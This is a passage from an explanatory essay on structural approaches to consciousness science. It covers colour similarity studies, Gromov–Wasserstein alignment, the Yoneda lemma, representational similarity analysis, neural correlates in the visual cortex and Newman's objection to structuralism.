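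No flat map can reproduce the table exactly, however. For any four points in ordinary space, joined in a ring, the product of the two distances across the ring is at most the sum of the products of its opposite sides. In the table, the product of the distances across is 8 × 9 = 72, but the sum for the sides is only 5 × 6 + 4 × 7 = 58. The rule holds in any number of dimensions, so adding more would not help. Multidimensional scaling can therefore only approximate the ratings. One possible layout puts red at (0, 0), green at (7.6, 0), yellow at (4.4, 3.1) and blue at (4.2, −5.2). The person's ratings, from smallest to largest, were 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the corresponding distances on this map are about 4.5, 5.4, 6.2, 6.7, 7.6 and 8.3. Every distance is slightly off, but the pairs stay in the same order.

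The table shows that red seemed closer to yellow than to green for this person, but not what any of the hues looked like to her. Without the labels, the same numbers could describe four smells or the distances between four towns. The labels refer to the coloured samples, not to the experiences they produced, so the table doesn't rule out that two people who give identical ratings see different colours. It also contains no evidence that she experienced anything at all. It leaves out brightness and every hue in between, and because it has only one number for each pair, it can't show whether red seems as close to yellow as yellow does to red.

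### Comparing two people without using colour names

Suppose a second person rates the same four hues. Researchers usually compare the two tables by checking whether both people gave similar numbers for red–yellow, red–green and so on. But this assumes that a red sample produces the same experience in both people, which is what we wanted to find out. Unsupervised alignment avoids this assumption by removing the labels and looking for the pairing between one person's hues and the other's that makes the distances agree best.

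Four hues allow 24 pairings. If the second person gave exactly the same ratings as the first, the correct pairing produces no mismatch. If we pair the first person's red with the second person's green and vice versa, four of the six distances are off by one point, and the squared errors add up to a mismatch of 4. Swapping yellow and blue in the same way gives 16. Every wrong pairing produces some mismatch, because no two of the six ratings are equal. But a mismatch of 4 is small enough that a little noise in the ratings could make a wrong pairing look best. Using more colours helps, because each colour then has more relations by which to identify it.

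With 93 colours there are more than 10<sup>144</sup> pairings, far too many to check one by one. Researchers therefore use a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which also allows one colour to correspond partly to several others. It minimises the quantity

Σ |D(i, j) − D′(k, l)|² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l),

where the sum runs over all colours i and j of one person and all colours k and l of the other. D and D′ are their tables of distances. Γ(i, k) is the share of colour i that the method assigns to colour k. A term is large when i and j are far apart for one person but their partners k and l are close together for the other, so the best Γ pairs colours that have similar relations to all the rest. Researchers use the labels only afterwards, to see whether red ended up with red.

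The technique can also show that two structures match only roughly. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* uses it to compare how people judged materials by sight with how they described them in words. The two structures matched on broad categories, but individual materials did not correspond one to one.

### The 93-colour study

The psychologist and neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, the neuroscientist Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues have applied this method to colour on a large scale. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, recruited native English speakers online. Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and then rated how different the discs looked on an eight-point scale. There were 4,371 possible pairs, including pairs of identical colours, so each participant with typical colour vision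 rated only 162, and each colour-blind participant rated 81. Everyone rated their pairs twice, and the researchers excluded people whose two sets of answers disagreed too much or who failed attention checks.

The researchers kept 426 of the 488 participants recruited from the general population. They kept 257 of the 548 who described themselves as colour-blind, after further tests with Ishihara plates, in which people look for a number hidden among coloured dots. Some plates were readable only with typical colour vision, and others were readable without it, which helped to catch people pretending to be colour-blind. Most of the 257 probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

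Nobody had rated enough pairs for a complete table, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. They drew 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison and aligned the two groups in each pair. The table below gives the average share of colours for which the same colour in the other group was the most likely match, or among the three or five most likely.

| Groups compared | Likeliest partner | Top three | Top five |
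|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Exact matches are hard to get in a set of 93 colours because neighbouring shades look much alike. Half the colours matched exactly, and the correct colour was nearly always among the top five. Careless answers from the colour-blind participants can't alone explain why their groups failed to align with the typical groups, because the colour-blind groups aligned well with each other. Kawakita and colleagues think the failure probably came from a local difference. Reds and greens lay close together in the colour-blind groups' space and far apart in the typical groups' space, although the two spaces had a similar overall shape.

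An ordinary correlation would have made this difference look smaller. In one example, the correlation was 0.66 between the tables of a typical and a colour-blind group, and 0.88 between those of two typical groups. In simulations, pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 ranged from almost perfect alignment to none. A fairly high correlation therefore doesn't show that each colour has the same place in both structures.

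The results do not establish that people with typical vision see the same red. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. Their caution is justified, since the team has also aligned people's colour ratings with those of language models. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to news coverage that presented the research as strong evidence of shared colour experience. The study also does not compare individuals. In the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), Oizumi said that the team "could not say anything about individual differences". Comparing two people would take more than about 4,000 ratings from each.

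Zimnicki and Rogers studied individual differences with fewer colours in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*. They built a separate three-dimensional space for each participant from judgements about 58 colours. Each space predicted held-back judgements by the same person significantly better than the alternative they compared it with. If people's colour spaces do differ, averaging over 128 people could hide the differences.

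It is also uncertain how far the ratings reflect experience. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that participants may draw on concepts as well as on how the colours look. For example, someone might rate two shades as similar partly because she would call both "green". But the ratings do not simply reproduce standard colour coordinates. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the team aligned the ratings of people with typical vision with the LAB colour space, which engineers designed so that equal steps look roughly equal. Only 4.3 per cent of the colours matched, compared with 5.4 per cent for RGB, the system that screens use. If small steps in colour added up to large differences, LAB should have done much better. Researchers may therefore get one colour space by counting just noticeable differences and another by asking people how different two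 colours look.

### Children and adults

Studies of children can help show how much colour structure depends on learning colour words. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study by the psychologist Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues in which children and adults rated the similarity of pairs drawn from nine colours. The children answered on a touch panel. The colour structures were quite similar across age groups and cultures, even at age three, although children and adults rated some pairs differently.

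According to Closer to Truth's *Tsuchiya's relational approach to consciousness*, earlier research often portrayed children's colour experience as vague or inconsistent, but that research relied mainly on asking children to name colours. A child who mixes up "blue" and "green" may see the difference but not know the words. A similarity task largely avoids this problem. But only about half of the three-year-olds finished it with reliable answers, and those who did may not be typical of their age. The study also used only nine colours, which give 36 pairs of different colours, so it could have missed finer differences.

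### The Yoneda lemma

Tsuchiya and the mathematician Hayato Saigo have argued that relations may be enough to characterise an experience completely. They take the idea from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by their relations to one another. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and one from B to C combine to give an arrow from A to C, and every object has an arrow to itself.

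According to the Yoneda lemma, a basic result of category theory, two objects are isomorphic if they receive the same arrows from every object and these arrows combine in the same way. Nothing in the category distinguishes isomorphic objects, so an object's arrows determine what it is up to isomorphism.

The lemma is easy to prove for numbers, if we draw an arrow from one number to another whenever the first is less than or equal to the second. Suppose A and B have arrows coming from exactly the same numbers. A has an arrow to itself, so it also has one to B, which means A ≤ B. By the same reasoning B ≤ A, so A and B are equal. A number can therefore be identified by its relations alone, much as Goodman identified a quality by what it matches.

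Tsuchiya and Saigo propose treating experiences as the objects of a category and relations such as similarity as its arrows. Researchers could then collect the relations between the redness of red and other experiences instead of describing that redness directly, which nobody can do very well. Because arrows have a direction, one colour can be more similar to a second than the second is to the first. This is useful because people's ratings of colours, faces and objects often violate the symmetry or triangle axioms of a metric, as Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026).

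The lemma is a theorem about categories, however, and applying it to experience depends on choosing the right arrows. If the arrows stand only for similarity, the lemma guarantees only that experiences with the same similarities are interchangeable in that category. It can't establish whether similarity captures everything about what the experiences are like. Researchers also have only a small sample of the relations, such as those among 93 colours.

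### Does experience have a metric?

When someone rates the difference between red and yellow as 5, the number comes from the rating scale, and the distance between the colors on a map is computed to fit such ratings. Nobody experiences the colors as 5 units apart. This raises the question of which parts of a quality space belong to experience and which only to the description.

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, argue that researchers have usually attributed structure to experience too freely. Many attribute a structure if its elements correspond to aspects of experience, such as particular colours, and its axioms hold. Incompatible structures can meet this condition. For example, a topology specifies which collections of points count as regions. We could count every collection of colours as a region, or we could divide the colours into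 two arbitrary groups and count only those groups, the whole set and the empty set. Both choices satisfy the axioms, but they contradict each other, and we can make either without considering what colours are like. Similarly, if a table of distances meets the condition, so does the same table with every number multiplied by ten.

Their own condition has two parts. The elements of the structure must be aspects of experience, and each relation or function in it must have a further aspect of experience that changes exactly when the relation or function breaks down. To apply the condition, a researcher considers variations, which are changes from one experience to another.

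Suppose someone looks at a reference chip and two other coloured chips, and the left one looks less similar to the reference than the right one. This difference in similarity is itself part of her experience. If the two chips swap colours, the colour that was on the left still looks less similar to the reference, so the relation between the colours and the experience of it both remain. If both chips instead change to new colours that look equally similar to the reference, the relation no longer holds and the experience of it disappears. Relative similarity therefore meets the condition, as long as people's judgements are consistent enough to form an order, which Kleiner and Ludwig assume but regard as an empirical question.

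A metric can be a useful tool, but it fails as a description of the structure of experience itself. Its distances are real numbers, which mathematicians construct with elaborate procedures, for instance from infinite sequences of fractions, and nothing in experience seems to correspond to these. Kleiner and Ludwig also consider using whole numbers to count the steps in similarity between two colours, but they reject this too because they doubt that anyone experiences two qualities as being a specific number of steps apart.

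In the four-hue example, the structure of the person's experience can therefore include red looking more like yellow than like green, but not one rating being 5 and the other 8. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, however, uses the sizes of the distances, so it compares descriptions that contain more than Kleiner and Ludwig would attribute to experience itself. Its results still have meaning because the researchers produced both descriptions in nearly the same way, but a match or mismatch might partly reflect how people use rating scales.

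The case against metrics depends on a judgement about what people experience, and it may be weaker for some senses than for others. A trained musician can hear that two notes are a fifth apart, and she seems to experience the size of the interval. Kleiner and Ludwig could answer that she hears a familiar quality and has learned to associate a number with it.

### Whole experiences

Most of this research concerns single features such as colour. A moment of experience usually includes sights, sounds, thoughts and bodily feelings at once, and several recent proposals are attempts to describe the structure of more of that experience.

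The simplest way to measure the structure of richer experiences is to ask people to compare them. Kuwamizu, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Sport Qualia*, suggest using this method to study what playing sport feels like. Researchers would not decide in advance which dimensions of the experience matter, and they could see where the experiences of coaches, elite athletes and beginners are similar or different.

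Ratings of whole experiences don't reveal how their parts, such as a scene's colour and shape, fit together. Knowing that a scene contains a coloured shape also doesn't tell us what the colour is like. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues therefore distinguish the structure within an experience (how its parts combine) from the structure between experiences (which ones resemble each other). They propose attaching a similarity structure to each part of an experience and then asking whether these structures fit together.

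Lee-Youngzie and colleagues use the visual field as their example, dividing it into a left half, a right half and the vertical strip where the halves meet. Kleiner and Ludwig had already argued that the regions of the visual field form a topology that meets their condition. People experience the places in a region as belonging together, and overlaps and combinations of regions seem to be regions too. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues add measures of what each region is like, using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local pieces of information combine into a consistent whole. Descriptions of the two halves of a scene, like two photographs in a panorama, fit together only if they agree where they overlap.

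The pieces may not fit together, because the parts of an experience affect one another. For example, the saturation of an object's colour can change how large the object looks, so people may judge its size differently when they see the shape alone than when they see it with its colour. A good description of the whole has to account for such conflicts. So far the proposal is a framework for experiments, and researchers would still have to collect similarity ratings for both the parts and the whole.

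Comparing whole experiences may also have limits. Joaquín Díaz-Boils, Tsuchiya and Camilo Signorelli (Mind and Matter, 2026) model an experience as a set of layers, some of which the subject actually experiences and others only potentially. Their assumptions give only a partial order, in which some pairs of experiences have no ranking. For instance, if one experience actually includes colour and sound and another includes sound and smell, neither ranks above the other. They conclude that consciousness has evolved into diverse modes of experience, and that species do not fall on a single scale from less to more conscious. This conclusion follows from their formal assumptions, not from measurements of any animal. It also concerns only ranking, so we might still find it easy to judge whether two experiences are similar even if we cannot rank them.

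## Do structures in the brain match structures in experience?

At least for colour, activity in some parts of the visual system roughly matches experience. In V4, an area of the visual cortex, the response to red is more like the response to orange than the response to green, just as red looks more like orange than like green. This isn't true of V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, even though researchers can tell which colour a person is looking at most accurately from activity in V1. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think such mismatches can help rule out brain areas as the basis of experience. They hope to make progress where the usual search for neural correlates has left the field divided.

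### Comparing seen and unseen stimuli

Neuroscientists usually look for neural correlates by comparing brain activity on trials where people see a stimulus with activity on trials where they miss it. In masking, for example, the experimenter flashes a picture and hides it with another, so that the participant can respond to the first without consciously seeing it. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and the person's experience switches between them although the images stay the same. Researchers also study patients with blindsight, who respond to objects in part of the visual field but say that they see nothing there.

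In *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, the philosopher Lukas Kob (2023) argues that this work has not led researchers to agree. One reason is that masking and rivalry may interfere with different processes, which makes their results hard to combine. A manipulation may also affect someone's ability to report a stimulus without changing the experience. There is some evidence that rivalry can happen unconsciously, so whatever makes the images switch may not be what makes one of them conscious. Even the blindsight cases are disputed, because some researchers think the patients have poor conscious vision rather than none.

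Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, describe a field divided between sensory and cognitive theories, with data supporting both. Experiments that avoid the problem of report by inferring what people see from signs such as eye movements have not settled the dispute. Smith (2026), in the review *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, concludes that these experiments largely agree with the older ones, and that activity towards the back of the brain often follows what people see even when they report nothing. But Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, cite recordings in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also carried visual information without any report.

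Comparing seen with unseen stimuli also leaves out much of what structural theories are about. Even if we knew exactly what changes in the brain when someone sees a red square she had previously missed, we might not know why it looked red to her and not green. To study this, structuralists show people stimuli they can see clearly and ask how the experiences relate to one another. Kob considers this an advantage because researchers don't have to establish whether a participant really saw the stimulus. But they still have to trust another kind of report, participants' judgements of similarity.

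### The structural similarity constraint

A neural event can reliably accompany an experience without being its basis. For instance, it might happen slightly earlier or be a side effect. *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre, 2021) calls such an event a merely statistical correlate and proposes a way to tell it from a "proper" correlate.

Fink and colleagues' position, neurophenomenal structuralism, holds that scientists identify an experience by its similarities to and differences from other experiences, and that the brain mirrors these relations. They are sympathetic to the stronger view that an experience has no character beyond these relations, but their argument about method does not require it.

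Mirroring concerns only relations. On a weather map, closely spaced lines stand for a steep change in air pressure, although the paper has no such change in pressure. In the same way, the neural states that go with similar colours only have to be similar to one another in some way, and nothing in the brain has to be red.

Fink and colleagues expect a structure-preserving mapping from neural states to experiences. Suppose it maps neural state n₁ to red, n₂ to orange and n₃ to green. If n₁ is closer to n₂ than to n₃, then red must look more like orange than like green. Several neural states may map to the same experience, because a person whose brain changes or who loses some neurons can go on seeing colours as before. But every experience in the domain being studied needs at least one neural state. Mathematicians call this kind of mapping a surjective homomorphism.

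The structural similarity constraint follows from this. A brain area can be a proper correlate of a family of experiences only if its activity has the same structure as that family. No area is likely to match perfectly, so applying the constraint means comparing how closely different areas match. It rules out areas that match poorly, and several areas can remain.

On this view, to find the neural correlate of a single shade of red, researchers must first map a person's whole colour space and find a neural system with the same structure. Only then can they work out which state of that system corresponds to the shade. They must also do this separately for different people. Fink and colleagues conclude that people with red–green colour blindness experience all colours differently, not only reds and greens. This holds only if a colour's relations to every other colour determine what it is like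 to experience it. The 93-colour study can't confirm their conclusion or rule it out, because similarity ratings alone do not show whether yellow also looked different to the colour-blind participants.

The constraint may be too easy to satisfy. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's structuralism on the grounds that we can arrange any two sets of elements so that their structures are similar. With so many neurons in a brain, someone could presumably find a relation that puts neural states in the order of the colour circle. Kob answers that researchers choose in advance to compare experienced similarity with the similarity of activity patterns, rather than searching through every possible relation. This seems right, though they still have to choose among many measures of neural similarity. Fink and colleagues also admit that the constraint rules out little for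 very simple experiences. If all we knew about hunger was that it differs from feeling full, we could find a matching structure almost anywhere in the brain.

### Representational similarity analysis

A common way to measure the match is representational similarity analysis. With brain scans, it works as follows.

1. Participants look at each stimulus many times during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels.
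2. For each stimulus, the researchers calculate the average response of every voxel in an area. In an area with 200 voxels, the pattern for red is a list of 200 numbers.
3. They calculate how far apart the patterns are for each pair of stimuli, for example by treating each pattern as a point in a 200-dimensional space and taking the straight-line distance. The resulting table is a representational dissimilarity matrix.
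4. They make a second table from people's similarity ratings of the same stimuli.
5. They calculate the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.
6. They shuffle the stimulus labels in one table many times to see how often chance produces a correlation as high.

The ratings of four hues in the previous section can serve as an example. The neural distances below are invented, and the ranks run from the most similar pair to the least.

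| Pair | Rating | Rank | Neural distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow–green | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Red–yellow | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Green–blue | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Blue–red | 7 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Red–green | 8 | 5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Yellow–blue | 9 | 6 | 2.2 | 5 |

The ranks differ by one in four of the six rows, so the squared differences d² add up to 4. With n = 6 pairs, the rank correlation is

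1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89.

A value of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The calculation uses only the order of the distances, so it assumes that people can compare the difference between two colours with the difference between another two, but not that they experience two colours as a certain number of units apart.

Four hues are too few to establish much, even though the match looks close. If we swap the labels "red" and "green" in the neural data, the rank correlation is again exactly 0.89. Two of the 24 possible labellings therefore reach this value, so a random labelling would do so about 8 per cent of the time, which is above the conventional 5 per cent threshold. More stimuli make the test stricter, since 8 hues give 28 pairs and 42 colours give 861.

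Irrelevant activity can also distort the result. If an area responds to brightness as well as hue, differences in brightness affect the neural distances even when the researcher is studying only hue. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* (2025) addresses this by isolating the part of the activity that carries information about the feature being studied and comparing distances only within that part.

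### Colour in the visual cortex

Fink and colleagues rely on the example of an fMRI study by Brouwer and Heeger (2009), *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*. Five people looked at eight hues of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in the LAB colour space. Meanwhile, they watched for a particular sequence of letters at the centre of the screen, so they were not judging the colours.

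Brouwer and Heeger first tried to work out from brain activity which hue a participant was looking at. Guessing would be right one time in eight. When they combined all the scanning sessions, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time using V1, but only about 25 per cent using MT+, an area best known for processing motion. They could also identify the hues from V2, V3, V4 and an area near V4 called VO1.

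They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity patterns vary most, to place the hues on a flat map. In V4 and VO1, hues that look alike were next to each other on the map, in their perceived order. No other area showed this, not even V1, whose activity predicted the hue best. The two results are compatible because an area can have a distinct pattern for every hue without having similar patterns for similar hues.

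Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for a proper correlate of colour experience, and that V1 is probably a merely statistical one. They note that Brouwer and Heeger again found V4 to be the best match in 2013, using a different colour space. The case against V1 is fairly good, to the extent that fMRI can detect V1's structure, but the case for V4 in particular is weaker because VO1 passed the same test in 2009.

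The test was also not very demanding. Brouwer and Heeger compared brain activity with LAB, not with their participants' own ratings, and LAB aligned poorly with people's ratings of 93 colours. LAB and the participants' ratings would probably put eight widely spaced hues in the same order, but they might differ on the finer distances. In *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons in and around the macaque counterpart of V4. Neurons in colour-sensitive patches called globs matched perceptual colour space well, and neurons between the patches matched it less clearly. But a simulation of cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, also put the hues in the right order while distorting the distances between them, so the right order is weak evidence that an area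 has the structure of experience.

A better test changes the colour that someone sees without changing the light that reaches her eyes. In fMRI experiments that did this with a form of rivalry, activity in V4 and VO1 corresponded to the perceived colour, while activity in V1 and V2 depended on the light. This supports the same division between early and later areas, and the physical stimulus cannot explain it.

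The structure also changes within a fraction of a second. In *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography*, Goddard and Mullen (2025) used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and tracks them far more closely in time than fMRI can. Eight people each completed over 3,800 trials with 42 colours (14 hues at three levels of brightness). Goddard and Mullen compared the neural distances with three sets of predictions, one based on the responses of the eye's colour receptors, one on how different the colours look, and one on whether people gave the colours the same name.

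All three predictions correlated significantly with the neural data, so a significant correlation with perceived difference isn't enough to show that a brain area has the same structure as experience. To separate the predictions, Goddard and Mullen calculated what each one explained that the others did not. They found that the responses first clustered into broad colour categories and later separated into finer differences within each category. This happened whether participants were matching exact colours or categories. A structuralist therefore has to say when the brain should match experience as well as where, and fMRI is too slow to test the timing.

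### Objects, textures and individual people

Researchers have found similar matches for other visual experiences. Fleming and Shea describe a study in which people judged how similar 118 pictures of objects were in shape, colour, function and background. The four kinds of similarity correlated with activity in different parts of the ventral visual cortex, the region along the underside of the brain that includes V4. In *Representational geometry* (2013), Kriegeskorte and Kievit report that the perceived similarity of textures such as metal, wood, glass and fur corresponds best to activity in the higher parts of this region. The match is poorer in V1, perhaps because V1 responds to simpler local features of an image.

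In these studies, a brain area might respond to physical similarity and have little to do with experience, because things that look alike are usually physically alike. One precaution is to include physical similarity as a rival explanation, as *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* (2026) does with pictures of food. It compares brain activity with the visual similarity of the pictures, with participants' ratings of how tasty, healthy and high in calories the foods were, and with objective categories such as sweet and savoury.

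Differences between people provide another check. Everyone in an experiment sees the same pictures, so the pictures' physical similarity can't explain why people's judgements differ. Kob cites research in which the structure of a person's own brain activity accounted for how her similarity judgements differed from other people's, while the structure participants had in common accounted for the judgements they shared. This is some of the best evidence that neural structure is connected with how things seem to people, although the results could also reflect differences in how people make the judgements.

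Kob also discusses experiments that did not use ratings. Participants looked for a picture from one category among pictures from another. They took longer to find a car among houses than a face among houses, and the similarity of the brain activity patterns for each pair of categories accounted for such differences. Kob takes this as a sign that the brain uses these structures and that they are not just a by-product. He sees another sign in artificial neural networks trained to recognise faces, whose middle layers organised faces in much the same way as human visual areas. This may mean that the structure is useful for recognising faces, but then it could arise for reasons that have nothing to do with experience.

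Smith concludes from a range of studies that distances between neural states follow the similarity of experiences for several of the senses. For vision, the evidence supports this as a claim about contents. Colours or objects that look more alike tend to evoke more similar activity in later visual areas, and this relation is often weaker or absent in V1. But most of the evidence is correlational, and it comes from stimuli that people saw consciously, so it leaves open whether unconscious perception has the same structure. Paßler and Doerig (2024) argue in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* that a structural match is not enough even to identify the neural correlate of a particular content. They think researchers must also consider the network of neural processes to which a structure belongs.

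### Fleming and Shea's proposal

Theories of consciousness mostly try to explain what makes a state conscious at all. Fleming and Shea reject the common assumption among researchers that any such theory can be combined with any account of what experiences are like. They argue that if part of what an experience is like consists in its relations to other experiences, a theory has to include brain processes that could produce those relations, which is harder for some theories than for others.

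How hard it is depends on which relations matter. People may experience only the relations between qualities that are present. Someone looking at a red cushion and an orange one would experience their similarity, but not their relations to green, which she isn't seeing. Fleming and Shea call this the "instantiated relations" view. They compare it with a thermometer, whose mercury stands at one level and doesn't show the other levels it could have reached.

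Fleming and Shea describe what they call the "whole-structure" view, on which the experience of red depends on the entire colour space, including colours the person is not seeing. They compare this with the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. If the map changes, the dot indicates something different even if it has not moved. On this view, a creature that could only ever experience one kind of flash would not experience it as having any particular colour. Fink and colleagues take a similar position on colour blindness.

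Localist theories, which hold that activity in sensory areas is enough for experience, are compatible with both views. The connections between neurons in a sensory area determine which patterns of activity it can produce, and the pattern at a given moment is one of these. If the whole structure matters, the current pattern and the network of connections could together be the basis of the experience.

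Global workspace theories also require the brain to broadcast sensory information, and higher-order theories require it to represent or monitor its own sensory states. In some versions, this further process has to reproduce the full content of the experience. Fleming and Shea put Stanislas Dehaene's workspace theory and David Rosenthal's higher-order theory in this group. These theories can allow for relations between colours that someone is seeing. But if the whole structure matters, the workspace or the higher-order state would have to reproduce the entire colour space whenever someone sees red. Leaner versions avoid this problem because their further process only lets sensory information through, for instance by marking it as reliable, without copying it.

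The evidence from the prefrontal cortex, which these theories often emphasise, is mixed. The recordings that carried visual information without report suggest that some content reaches it. But the activity is briefer than in sensory areas, and its structure stretches or shrinks along different dimensions depending on the task. Nobody has established whether this structure matches people's similarity judgements. Fleming and Shea point out that those judgements can also change with the task, so a flexible neural structure might still match them. If the prefrontal cortex does not match, the structural similarity constraint would exclude it as a proper correlate of colour. Fink and colleagues allow that it might still be necessary for consciousness without determining which colour a person sees.

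Fleming and Shea propose testing the two views by changing the structure while keeping the current activity the same. Suppose an experimenter disabled the neurons that allow a person to see green, then artificially produced exactly the pattern of activity that used to go with red. If only instantiated relations matter, she should have the same experience of red as before, whereas her experience should change if the whole structure matters. The pattern has to be identical, because otherwise a change in the pattern could explain the change in experience. Such interventions are currently feasible mainly in animals, whose experiences are hard to investigate, so Fleming and Shea suggest starting with behavioural tests of which stimuli seem similar to the animals.

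They also cite an experiment on people as evidence for the whole-structure view. Training designed to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field changed how far apart other, untrained points seemed. The result suggests that local connections affect the experience of space. But the training may also have changed the activity that the untrained points evoked, so the experiment does not meet the standard that Fleming and Shea set for themselves.

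### Replies to Fleming and Shea

The commentary *Beyond Accommodation* welcomes the interest in structure but argues that integrated information theory (IIT) had already predicted many of these points, and that Fleming and Shea only fit them into other theories afterwards. IIT starts from claimed essential features of experience and is used to infer what a physical system must be like to have them. The complaint has some force, since a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it. It applies less to the experiments that Fleming and Shea propose, because nobody knows yet how those would turn out.

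*Beyond Accommodation* also questions whether functionalists can consistently accept such claims, and discusses "silent units", neurons that are not firing. Disabling a silent neuron changes nothing about the brain's activity at that moment. Yet on the whole-structure view it could change what the person is experiencing, because it removes some of the brain's possible states. This looks awkward for someone who thinks that experience depends on what the brain is doing. A functionalist could reply that a system's function includes how it would respond to other inputs, which disabling the neuron does change. But she would then have to accept that an experience can depend on responses that never occur.

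The neuroscientist Chen Song (2025), in *Understanding the qualitative nature of human consciousness*, supports the approach but identifies two foundational challenges. The first is how to get from the similarities between experiences to the quality of each one. Even a neural table that matched the four-hue ratings perfectly would not show what any of the hues looked like. The second is how to connect the quality of an experience with the nature of the neural activity itself. Representational similarity analysis cannot do this alone, because it keeps only the distances between activity patterns.

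## What would a match between brain and experience explain?

Suppose neuroscientists found a brain area whose activity matched someone's colour experience perfectly, so that ranking pairs of colours by similarity gave the same order in both. They would have good reason to keep studying that area, but they might not have explained anything about the person's experience. If structure is defined loosely enough, any two collections of the same size match, so the finding might be trivial. Even a nontrivial match would link two structures the researchers already knew, and might not tell them why experience has the structure it does.

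### Three tones and three objects

Russell's structuralism, set out in 1927, held that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world, not of what physical things are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. If all we know is that some relation gives a collection of things a certain structure, we know only how many things there are.

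Three sounds are enough to show why. Someone hears a quiet tone, a medium one and a loud one. Mathematically, a relation between two things is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can write "louder than" as

{(medium, quiet), (loud, quiet), (loud, medium)}.

Now take a key, a spoon and a coin, and write

{(spoon, key), (coin, key), (coin, spoon)}.

This is also a relation, and it has the same form. If we pair the quiet tone with the key, the medium one with the spoon and the loud one with the coin, the mapping preserves the structure perfectly. We made the relation by copying the pairs, so the coin does not have to be heavier or shinier than the spoon. Copying works for any structure, as long as there are enough objects. We could give 93 pebbles the structure of colour experience by assigning to each pair of pebbles the number that people gave to a pair of colours.

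It follows that "some relation on these three brain states has the structure of loudness" is true of any three brain states, and of any three states of the liver. We also can't tell from a relation's form which relation it is. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, points out that if we know only that ">" puts some objects in order, it could mean "greater than", "older than" or "more jealous than".

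### What the problem threatens

Most studies of the brain avoid this problem because researchers choose the relation in advance, so an area can fail the test, as V1 did. A milder form of the problem returns when researchers can choose among many measures. Suppose they try 20 unrelated measures of neural activity on the three tones. Each has a one in six chance of putting the tones in the right order, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. With eight tones, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about one in 2,000. Researchers can therefore reduce the risk of a chance match by choosing measures beforehand or by testing richer structures.

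The problem also affects claims about experience itself. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that it makes the usual condition for attributing a structure to experience trivial. He and Ludwig had already criticised this condition as too loose. A relation of the right form always exists if there are enough qualities, so meeting the condition shows only that there are enough. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that experience is nothing but structure, or that its structure is all we can know.

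An experimenter can get round the difficulty with human participants by playing two tones and saying that she means the way the second sounds louder, but she can't do this with a bat. We would therefore learn almost nothing about what bats experience from a theory that assigned them an abstract structure without specifying which experienced relations it described. Kleiner thinks the problem has gone largely unnoticed because few theories of consciousness are advanced enough to predict such structures.

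### Restricting the relations

The obvious reply is that the pairs of household objects were artificial and should not count. The philosopher David Lewis proposed considering only natural relations, and Chalmers accepts a solution of this kind. A difference in firing rate would presumably be a natural relation, while being paired on an arbitrary list would not.

Newman had considered a similar defence. He thought it would force Russell's supporters to separate "important" relations from "trivial" ones, which is much harder to justify than separating real relations from fictitious ones. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* suggests that we can avoid judging importance by considering which structure came first. A construction that depends on an earlier theory would rank below that theory. This fits the example, since nobody could have written the pairs of objects without first knowing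 the order of the tones.

Kleiner objects that scientists may change their views about which relations are natural, and that we may need to know more than structure to identify the natural ones. I think these objections are only a limited problem for neuroscience, since neuroscientists know a good deal about neurons besides their abstract structure. The objections are a bigger problem for someone who holds that everything is structure, because she needs something besides structure to determine which relations are natural.

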